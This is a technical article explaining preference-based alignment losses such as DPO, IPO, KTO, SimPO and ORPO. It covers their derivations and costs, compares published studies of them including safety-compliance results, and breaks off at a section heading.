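# What changing the loss can and cannot fix in preference-based alignment

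## How preference training works, and what a change of loss leaves fixed

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for shaping a language model's behaviour with comparisons between responses. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It then usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate given responses. Preference training comes next and uses preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another model) has marked as chosen (better) and the other as rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) groups this stage with SFT and a newer kind of training on tasks with verifiable answers, and describes its effect as mostly a matter of style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

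A trained model may ramble, have learned from wrong labels, or give false answers that pleased the judge. The easiest remedy is to keep the stored pairs and change the training formula, known as the loss, or the weight on each example. Other remedies require new data, fresh responses from the model in training, or a better judge. Which flaws a change to the loss or the weights can fix depends on what the loss does with each pair.

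### From comparisons to a reward

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The policy $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard assumption about judges is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers one response to another at

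$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2, its chance is about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both can't be detected from comparisons.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this assumption in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$ over the stored pairs. They then train the policy to maximise

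$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

expected reward minus β times a penalty for drift. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from it: the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A large β keeps the policy close to its start. The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which it trained, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

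Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate this objective directly. The classic solution is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards those that scored better than expected, limiting the size of each step. A separate network, the critic, predicts the expected score.

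### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, works because the objective above has an exact solution that can be written as a formula. Lambert works through the algebra in small steps in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject, and the outline here follows that order.

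Take one prompt. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit under one expectation. Reversing the sign and dividing by β turns the maximisation into

$$\min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator holds the reference policy's probabilities, each scaled up according to reward. These scaled values do not add up to one, so they are not yet a distribution. Dividing by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, known as the partition function, makes them one:

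$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Nobody can use that formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

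$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that a language model can compute. Putting the policy in training where $\pi^*$ stood, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices, yields the DPO loss:

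$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the stored pairs. The quantity β times the log ratio of the policy's to the reference policy's probability is the implicit reward, written $\hat r(x,y)$. It plays the part that the reward model's score plays in RLHF.

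Because of the cancellation, a stored pair fixes the gap between two implicit rewards but not their common level. Probabilities must add up to one over all responses, so any probability the two stored responses lose goes to others, including ones that appear nowhere in the data. How much this matters depends on coverage, meaning how well the stored responses represent those a trained policy might produce.

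### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Differentiating the loss shows what one training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\;\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r)-\hat r(x,y_c)\big).$$

The logarithm of the fraction is a difference of two log probabilities, so each step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight $w$ is the sigmoid of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the chosen one's, so it is close to one when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

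Suppose β is 0.1, and training has moved the log ratio of the chosen response to +2 and that of the rejected one to −3. The policy now gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its reference probability, and the rejected response about a twentieth of its reference probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.474$, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)\approx 0.378$. At the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical, the loss was 0.693 and the weight was 0.5. Training has therefore multiplied the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $e^5$, about 148, but reduced the pair's gradient weight by only about a quarter.

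A margin of 0.5 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry preference of 62%. If many judges had compared these two responses and 62% had picked the chosen one, the opposing gradients would balance at this margin. But a typical dataset holds a single verdict per pair, so there is no opposing gradient, the weight never reaches zero, and training keeps widening the gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, the optimal DPO policy gives the loser probability zero whatever the value of β. With only a few comparisons, a true preference of 80% can look like certainty. The paper also suggests that RLHF may suffer less in practice because a trained reward model rarely fits the infinite reward gap that a certain preference implies, and this underfitting restrains the policy.

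Subtracting 4 from both log ratios leaves −2 and −7. The chosen response is now about one-seventh as likely as it was under the reference policy, but the margin is still 0.5, the loss 0.474 and the weight 0.378. Because DPO's loss stays the same when both log ratios fall equally, it allows likelihood displacement, in which the probability of chosen responses falls during training even as their lead over rejected ones grows.

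### Four other losses

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss. Four recur throughout the literature, and each answers a particular complaint.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), from the same paper by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, addresses the gap's unlimited growth. It replaces the log-sigmoid with the squared distance between the log-ratio gap and a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5. The worked pair already has a gap of 5, so its IPO loss is zero, and widening the gap would raise the loss.

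In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) replace pairs with single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. This estimate takes little compute because the method matches prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts instead of generating new text. Two weights, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, set how much desirable and undesirable examples count.

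DPO rewards a ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, but a deployed model generates text from its own probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) designed *SimPO* to address this mismatch. They found that, because of it, the chosen response had the higher average log-likelihood in only about half of the training pairs after DPO training. Their loss uses the average log probability per token as the reward and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a margin γ. It has no KL term, so they rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy close to where it started.

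Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) addresses a side effect of SFT. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone and found that the probability of the rejected responses rose too, since both were fluent replies in the same domain. They therefore added a penalty to the SFT loss, which removes the need for a reference policy and a separate SFT stage.

In the table, $\Delta$ is the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of a response, $\ell$ is its average log probability per token under the policy, and $p=e^{\ell}$. Subscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses.

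| Method | Loss | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)\big)$ | The baseline; needs pairs and a reference policy |
| IPO | $\big(\Delta_c-\Delta_r-\tfrac{1}{2\tau}\big)^2$ | Sets a finite target for the gap |
| KTO | Desirable: $\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\Delta-z_0))\big)$; undesirable: $\lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\Delta))\big)$ | Scores single responses against a reference point, so pairs are unnecessary |
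| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_c-\beta\ell_r-\gamma)$ | Averages over length, adds a margin, drops the reference policy |
| ORPO | $-\ell_c-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log\tfrac{p_c}{1-p_c}-\log\tfrac{p_r}{1-p_r}\big)$ | Adds an odds-ratio penalty to SFT, drops the reference policy |

DPO, IPO and SimPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. KTO is pointwise because it pushes each score separately. ORPO combines a pairwise penalty with an SFT term that acts on the chosen response alone. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) states the distinction in terms of gradients. Shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged, so the loss does not directly push their common level up or down, though that level can still drift as a side effect of updates to the ranking. A pointwise loss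 generally does change under such a shift. For the worked pair, with $z_0$ held at zero and both weights at one, subtracting 4 from each log ratio raises the summed KTO loss from 0.876 to 0.882 and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

All five losses can train a model offline, using the same stored file. The responses in such a file often come from other models. Rafailov and colleagues meant the pairs to come from the reference policy, but expected developers to reuse public datasets in practice. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, they recommend first fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses, so that the reference policy at least resembles that model.

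Training can also use on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the policy being trained or from a recent copy of it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the range from online to offline training with one parameter, $s$, the number of training steps between refreshes of the copy that generates responses. At $s=1$, every response comes from the latest weights and training is fully online. Larger values give semi-online training, and if the copy is never refreshed, training is offline. DPO's loss accepts responses from any source, so an experimenter can vary $s$ without changing the loss.

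### Four levers

A developer can therefore try to fix a flawed model in four ways: reweight the stored examples, change the stored data, sample from the current policy, or change who or what judges the responses. These options differ in the information they add.

From here on, a loss-level change means any change to the training formula or to example weights that adds no new responses or judgements. Such a change can still matter a good deal. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable responses in a dataset, raised the weight on the rest to 13.33, and still got a better 7-billion-parameter model from KTO than from DPO on the full set, as judged by GPT-4. The higher weight corrected the imbalance between good and bad examples but could not restore the discarded responses, though discarding them did little harm on that measure.

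Changing the stored data brings in new prompts, responses or pairs. Hong and colleagues trained the same base model with the same loss, once on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and once on a cleaned version of similar size. With the cleaned data, the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. On the harder second version it rose from 11.3% to 12.2%, which is within the margin of error.

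Sampling from the current policy produces responses that the model has only just begun to give, including new mistakes, which a dataset collected beforehand can't contain. These responses have no labels, so they have to be scored during training. If the old reward model scores them, no new human judgement is added. The policy learns from that reward model's scores on new text, so mistakes it fails to detect go uncorrected.

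Changing the judge changes the preference labels, even for responses already in the dataset. The new judge might be a person with more expertise, a stronger reward model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer. When Meng and colleagues switched to a stronger reward model to rank their responses, their results improved significantly.

Published results often combine several changes. The best-known figure for SimPO is a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.1% for the Gemma 2 model it started from. That run used the SimPO loss on responses generated by the starting model and labeled by the stronger reward model. The 21-point gain reflects the combination of loss, responses and labels, and only the paper's comparisons of losses on the same data can isolate the effect of the loss. Lambert holds that the algorithm matters far less than the base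 model and the data.

Filtering is a form of reweighting, because dropping an example is the same as giving it weight zero. But the reason for dropping it may depend on information from outside the dataset. A rule that removes pairs with very long chosen responses uses only the dataset, whereas one that removes pairs where a stronger model disagrees with the label adds that model's judgement, and any improvement comes partly from that judgement. The same is true of example weights supplied by an outside model.

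This division differs from the usual one. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort methods by preference model, regularisation and data distribution. The first two are mostly properties of the formula, and the scheme has no separate category for the source of the judgements. It suits choosing between algorithms, but working out what a repair can fix requires treating that source separately.

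### What each lever costs

| Lever | Sampling | Labelling | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or a new loss | None | None | Another training run on stored text |
| New stored data | Once, before training, if models write the responses | Once per new pair | One round of generation, then a training run |
| Sampling from the current policy | Throughout training | A score for every fresh response | Generation and judging inside the training loop |
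| A new judge | None if it relabels old responses | All affected pairs again | Small for a compact reward model, larger for a strong model, plus a training run |

Most of the compute gap comes from generation, since a model writes a response one token at a time but can score a finished one in a single pass. PPO also uses more memory. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, it keeps a reward model and a critic alongside the policy, while DPO stores no reward network and generates nothing. DPO still needs the reference policy's probabilities, but these never change, and Lambert notes that computing them once in advance cuts peak memory by about half. SimPO and ORPO don't need them at all. Semi-online training reduces the overhead of synchronising the generator with the trainer, but it still has to generate and score new text.

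The cost of labelling depends more on whether a person or a model does the judging than on the training method. Human comparisons are scarce and expensive. Ratings of single responses as good or bad are more abundant and quicker to collect, which was the original motivation for KTO. Most DPO training today uses preferences from a strong model, so the cost of a label is the cost of running that model.

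A new loss also needs its own tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO, and that good settings for DPO may not work for KTO, even for parameters with the same name. Meng and colleagues found careful tuning crucial for every offline method they tried. Switching losses therefore requires several training runs to find good settings, and a comparison that skips this search may measure the effect of the settings rather than the loss.

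## Head-to-head comparisons of loss functions

A paper that introduces a new loss usually compares it with DPO on a single combination of model, data and settings. These combinations differ between papers, so readers can't rank the published gains against one another. Two studies have each tested many losses in a single pipeline, one with fixed settings and the other with settings tuned separately for each loss.

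### Twenty variants with one recipe

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with DPO and 19 alternative losses. Each loss was run five times with different random seeds, which determine chance choices such as the order of training examples. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at 7,473 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The score was the percentage of 1,319 test problems solved.

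Plain DPO averaged 49.76%. Eleven alternatives scored higher, up to 53.89% for ORPO, and eight scored lower, down to 38.23% for SimPO. After a correction for multiple tests, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and should focus on data, scale or the type of training.

"No significant winner" does not mean that the 20 losses are equal, as ORPO's result shows. Its five runs had a mean of 53.89 and a standard deviation of 0.60, against 49.76 and 2.27 for DPO. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

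$$t = \frac{53.89-49.76}{\sqrt{0.60^2/5+2.27^2/5}} = \frac{4.13}{1.05}\approx 3.9.$$

If the two losses were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about 1.3% of the time (p = 0.013), which passes the usual 5% threshold. But Li ran 19 such tests, and 19 independent tests at 5% would produce at least one false alarm about 62% of the time. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO's result is not significant at that threshold.

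The uncorrected 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Given these spreads, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6.3 points to pass the corrected test. Li writes that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point lead failing that test. The experiment rules out very large gains over DPO but does not rule out moderate ones. A moderate gain for ORPO would not be surprising, because its loss includes an SFT term, and SFT alone on reference solutions reached 54.36% in the same study.

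### The seed bug

The ORPO test depends on how much DPO's scores vary across seeds, and that estimate is in doubt. After the main runs, Li discovered that the training code never passed the seed to the PyTorch component that shuffles the data, so runs with different seeds were identical. In a smaller comparison at the same model size, DPO scored exactly 51.18% three times.

Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three working seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, with SFT first, followed by IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO. But DPO's score fell to an average of 49.08%, and SimPO's fell from 43.44% to 38.67%.

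The 20-variant experiment remains harder to interpret. Li reports that 12 of the variants ended training with identical losses at all five seeds and attributes this to the same fault. Yet the results show a non-zero spread in accuracy for every variant. Identical models that generate text without randomness should get identical scores, and the paper does not explain this discrepancy.

If DPO's three corrected runs (49.58, 49.43 and 48.22) replace the original five, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.001, making ORPO significantly better than DPO. Li did not retrain ORPO after the fix, so this comparison mixes runs from before and after it and can't settle which method is better. But it shows how much the headline result depends on one uncertain standard deviation.

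Li also ranks choices by their effect on accuracy: about 50 points for model scale, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for online over offline training, and 1 for the loss. The effect of the loss is close to the 1.2-point gap between DPO, IPO and KTO before the fix, but that gap was 3.2 points afterwards.

The 9-point figure compares DPO with SGRPO, a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). SGRPO samples four answers to each problem and shifts probability towards those that score above the group's average, and it reached 58.00%. It learns from a score for each new answer, while DPO learns from a stored preference between two existing answers, so the comparison changes both the training signal and the sampling. SFT, which is offline like DPO, came within 3.6 points of SGRPO. The loss also mattered a great deal within online training. GSPO, which applies its loss to whole responses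 where SGRPO works token by token, reached only 39.58%, although that score comes from an early checkpoint.

### SimPO's move from worst to best

The ranking of the offline methods reversed at 7 billion parameters, with SimPO moving from last to first. Li used full training for the smaller models but trained the 7B models with LoRA, which saves compute by updating only a small set of added weights. To test whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3B model both ways. SimPO scored 6.90% both times and the other methods' scores barely changed, so LoRA alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

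Answer format explains much more. The main score uses strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the prescribed format. A flexible rule extracts a number from less regular text. The two rules give different winners at 7B:

| Method | Strict matching (%) | Flexible extraction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
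| SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |

SimPO ranks fourth of five under flexible extraction. Its first place reflects better formatting more than better arithmetic, and Li also attributes the reversal to format. In the 3B results, whether the original DPO run appears to help depends on the scoring rule. It raised strict accuracy from 10.69% to 16.45% but lowered flexible accuracy from 62.93% to 42.91%.

Differences between methods almost disappeared on tests other than GSM8K. At 1.5B, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.54 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Li notes that SimPO rose from last to second on MATH, but each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so that order means little. On three benchmarks of general reasoning and common sense, the spread was 0.47 points, and no method moved the starting model's average by more than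 0.29. At 7B, the spread was 9.4 points on GSM8K and 0.71 on the general benchmarks. All the training problems came from GSM8K, so these results may show only that brief training on school mathematics changes little else in a model. They don't show whether losses would differ on MATH after training on competition problems.

### Eight losses, each tuned

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* took the opposite approach to settings, searching over at least six values of β and usually four learning rates for each loss, then comparing the best results. The whole project used about 651 days of GPU time, compared with roughly 10 days for Li's.

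DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, and the paper classes the other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, as pointwise. The researchers removed the SFT term from ORPO and ASFT, ran SFT as a separate stage first, and gave both losses a β parameter. In a preliminary test on an 8B Llama model, adding the separate stage and removing the SFT term together raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. When they added the stage but kept the SFT term, ORPO scored only 13.4%.

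The main experiments trained Llama models for chat on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. An easier task used pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives each loss's best result. The summary column shows the percentage of wins against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval columns show length-controlled win rates. ArenaHard is a benchmark of difficult prompts, with responses also judged by a model.

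| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | ArenaHard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 35.6 | 5.02 | 10.27 | 2.6 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 17.3 |
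| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 13.5 |

At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, by an average of 5.1 and 4.9 points respectively. At 3B, the average AlpacaEval gap is half a point, and a pointwise loss scores highest on summaries. The pairwise losses' AlpacaEval scores at 8B span 1.4 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.8, so their order is uncertain.

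The researchers tested the grouping by comparing the gaps from all 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two sets of four. The actual division, with the four pairwise losses in one set, gave the largest gap on every 8B measure, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest value this test can produce. This result means that the four pairwise losses took the top four places, but it does not measure the size of the gap. On ArenaHard at 3B, the p-value was the same with a gap of only 1.4 points.

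Two further checks support the 8B result. Averaging each loss's three best configurations shows the same separation, so the separation doesn't depend on one lucky run. All four pairwise losses also came out ahead on Mistral 7B, which is from a different model family, although IPO led on AlpacaEval and SimPO on ArenaHard.

The cleanest comparisons keep the score fixed and change only how the loss uses it. ORPO and ASFT both score a response by its odds, and ORPO, which uses the pairwise form, leads ASFT by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval with an 8B model. The researchers also tested the pairwise form with two other scores on mathematics, using a 14B Qwen 2.5 model, and it led by 2.4 points with the first and 0.9 with the second. The second score, based on a different form of KL divergence, did poorly either way, and even its pairwise version reached only 28.4%, against 32.8% for DPO. So the paper's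 conclusion that the choice of score is secondary holds among the established losses but doesn't extend to every possible score.

### Prompt bias and model capacity

The paper's explanation relies on prompt-specific bias, its term for the average score a model gives to the responses for one prompt. This average varies across prompts. A pairwise loss does not directly train the model to change it, whereas a pointwise loss usually does.

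Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The order is already right. ASFT's loss, with β at one, is $-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log\sigma(-r_r)$, and adding the same small amount to both scores changes it at the rate

$$\sigma(r_c)+\sigma(r_r)-1 = 0.881+0.731-1 = 0.612.$$

The positive value means that the model can reduce its loss by lowering both scores together, which doesn't improve the ranking. According to the paper, these adjustments take up capacity that the model could have used to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. A large model on an easy task has enough capacity for both, while a small model on a hard task makes little progress on either, so the pairwise advantage should appear between these extremes, as it did with the 7B and 8B models on chat.

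A toy experiment reproduces the pattern. The researchers trained networks with one to eight hidden units to rank pairs of numbers. In one condition, they added a constant to both numbers for half of the prompts. Pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate at every network size without this bias. When the bias was present, their results overlapped with one hidden unit, pairwise losses were more accurate with three, and the two types converged above four. The pointwise losses removed more of the bias, though.

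The evidence is thinner for the trained Llama models. At 8B, differences between prompts accounted for a larger share of the variation in scores for pairwise models, as the explanation predicts, but the 3B results were mixed. The researchers had no independent measure of how difficult each task was for each model, and without one, almost any pattern of gaps could fit the explanation after the fact. They also leave open whether removing prompt bias is useful in itself.

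### Fixed against tuned settings

The tuned study casts doubt on Li's worst result. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With those values, a pair reaches SimPO's target only when the average log probability per token of the chosen response exceeds that of the rejected one by γ/β, or 5. That makes the typical chosen token about 148 times as likely as the typical rejected one. Few pairs of fluent answers could meet that target, so the loss keeps pushing hard on nearly all of them. The tuned study searched for SimPO's best settings on mathematics with the 7B Qwen 2.5 model and arrived at β = 20 and a target gap of 0.8, with a learning rate less than a third of Li's. For DPO on the same task, the best β was 0.1, the value Li had fixed.

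Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults and argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion. But Meng and colleagues recommend a γ/β ratio of 0.5, a tenth of Li's. And tuning β alone, with the learning rate held at its earlier best, raised ASFT's AlpacaEval score at 8B by 8.3 points and ORPO's by 3.5. On the summary task, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. Many of the differences in Li's list are smaller than that, so a comparison with fixed settings can't show whether a method scored poorly because of its loss or because of its tuning.

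Even after tuning, SimPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K with the 7B model, the lowest of the eight tuned losses and about four points behind DPO. Li's flexible scores at 7B show a similar gap. This agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different training data and different versions of the model. SimPO's settings probably explain much of its 11.5-point deficit at 1.5B, but a smaller weakness on this benchmark seems real.

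The ranking of losses also depends on the task. SimPO, tuned in both cases, had the best ArenaHard score at 8B but the lowest GSM8K score at 7B. The advantage of pairwise losses also appeared at a larger model size in mathematics. Averaged over six benchmarks, pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 7B, but at 14B all four pairwise losses (31.5% to 32.8%) scored higher than all four pointwise ones (30.8% to 31.0%). In Li's corrected runs at 1.5B, the pointwise loss KTO scored two points above DPO. A developer who chose a loss based on small mathematics experiments could easily pick the wrong one for a larger chat model.

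Neither study found a loss that reliably beats a well-tuned DPO across models and tasks. The tuned study also found that some losses are reliably worse at certain scales, which Li's averages at 1.5B could not show.

### Failures that the usual scores miss

A model can score well on problem accuracy or win rate and still have learned something its developers did not want. The training loss is even less informative. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that optimising DPO and similar objectives does not correspond to optimising win rate. In Li's experiment, a variant called SPPO outscored DPO by 2.8 points even though its loss diverged to 84. Studies that test models on data unlike their training data, or measure something other than overall quality, better show what the usual scores leave out.

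Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained 7B and 8B models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and then asked them to summarise news articles. A judge model compared each summary with a human reference. The Llama model won 89.87% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 58.09% on news when trained with DPO, 62.57% and 58.78% with GRPO, and 44.30% and 59.69% with PPO. They interpret GRPO's small drop as a sign of robustness. But all three methods scored within two points of one another on news, so DPO's 27-point lead over GRPO on Reddit posts neither helped nor hurt it there.

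New training data had a much larger effect on news summaries than the choice of loss. The researchers used summaries written by a larger "teacher" model as the chosen responses and the dataset's original summaries as the rejected ones. DPO's win rate rose to 78.50%, while KTO reached 83.01% and ORPO 82.38%. Plain SFT on the teacher's summaries, which uses no preference loss, reached 83.37%.

Despite these high win rates, the models had begun to fit unrelated articles into one template, which opened with "The article discusses" and moved on to what the author argues or recommends. This template appeared in about 10% of their summaries, close to the teacher's rate, but in only 0.2% of the human references. Across 16 sampled summaries of the same article, a measure of how much they differed in meaning fell to between 0.07 and 0.08 for the offline methods, compared with 0.46 after SFT and 0.24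 after DPO on the Reddit data. Each summary was fluent by itself, so a judge that read them one at a time could not detect the repetition.

The judge's instructions can also hide a failure. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on cookery questions. One DPO model, asked about putting vegetables under a roasting turkey, replied at length about fat run-off, smoke and the danger of an oven fire. With ordinary instructions, the judge gave this model a win rate of 61.45%. When the researchers told the judge to consider whether answers suited the cookery forum, the model's win rate fell to 57.62%, while that of a DPO model trained on the teacher's cookery answers rose from 75.52% to 79.00%.

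Losses differ more on safety tests than in most of the chat and mathematics results. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained an older model, LLaMA-7B, on a mixture of general and safety preferences, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests. One test set came from the same source as the safety training data, and the other two, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, were new to the model. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model answered when generating with little randomness.

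| Method | Familiar source | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

On requests similar to the training data, the four preference methods were within six points of one another. On DataAdvisor, ORPO complied with half of the harmful requests and DPO with fewer than 3%. Excessive caution doesn't explain this gap, since no method wrongly refused more than about 2% of harmless requests. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would have missed almost all of the gap.

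The experiment by Janiak and colleagues can't show that DPO is inherently the safer loss, because they tuned only PPO's KL penalty and gave KTO the same learning rate as DPO, although KTO usually needs a higher one. ORPO, whose loss keeps an SFT term, stayed closest to the SFT model, which was trained without safety examples.

The order even reverses on other models. Karouzos and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on preferences about cybercrime requests and tested it on requests about violence. Without a prior SFT stage, 76.49% of responses passed an automated safety filter after KTO, and 58.12% after DPO. In another run, SFT on a teacher's safe answers brought the pass rate to 95.64%. Further training on the teacher's data with DPO cut it to 63.14%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. The Llama model showed no comparable drop under DPO. Changing the loss can therefore shift a safety measure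 by more than 30 points with the same data, but which loss does better depends on the model and the set-up.

All these results except the mathematics scores rely on a model as the judge. Janiak and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of safety decisions, which depend largely on whether a model refused. On helpfulness, the judge in the domain-shift study agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The judge is therefore a fair stand-in for an ordinary reader, but it would probably also accept a false answer that persuades that reader.

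## Loss changes aimed at falling likelihood and over-optimisation

In the experiment by Karouzos and colleagues, an OLMo model that already gave safe answers became much less safe after further training with DPO. Likelihood displacement is one possible cause, since DPO's loss lets both responses in a pair lose probability.

### Scaling both probabilities by 0.9

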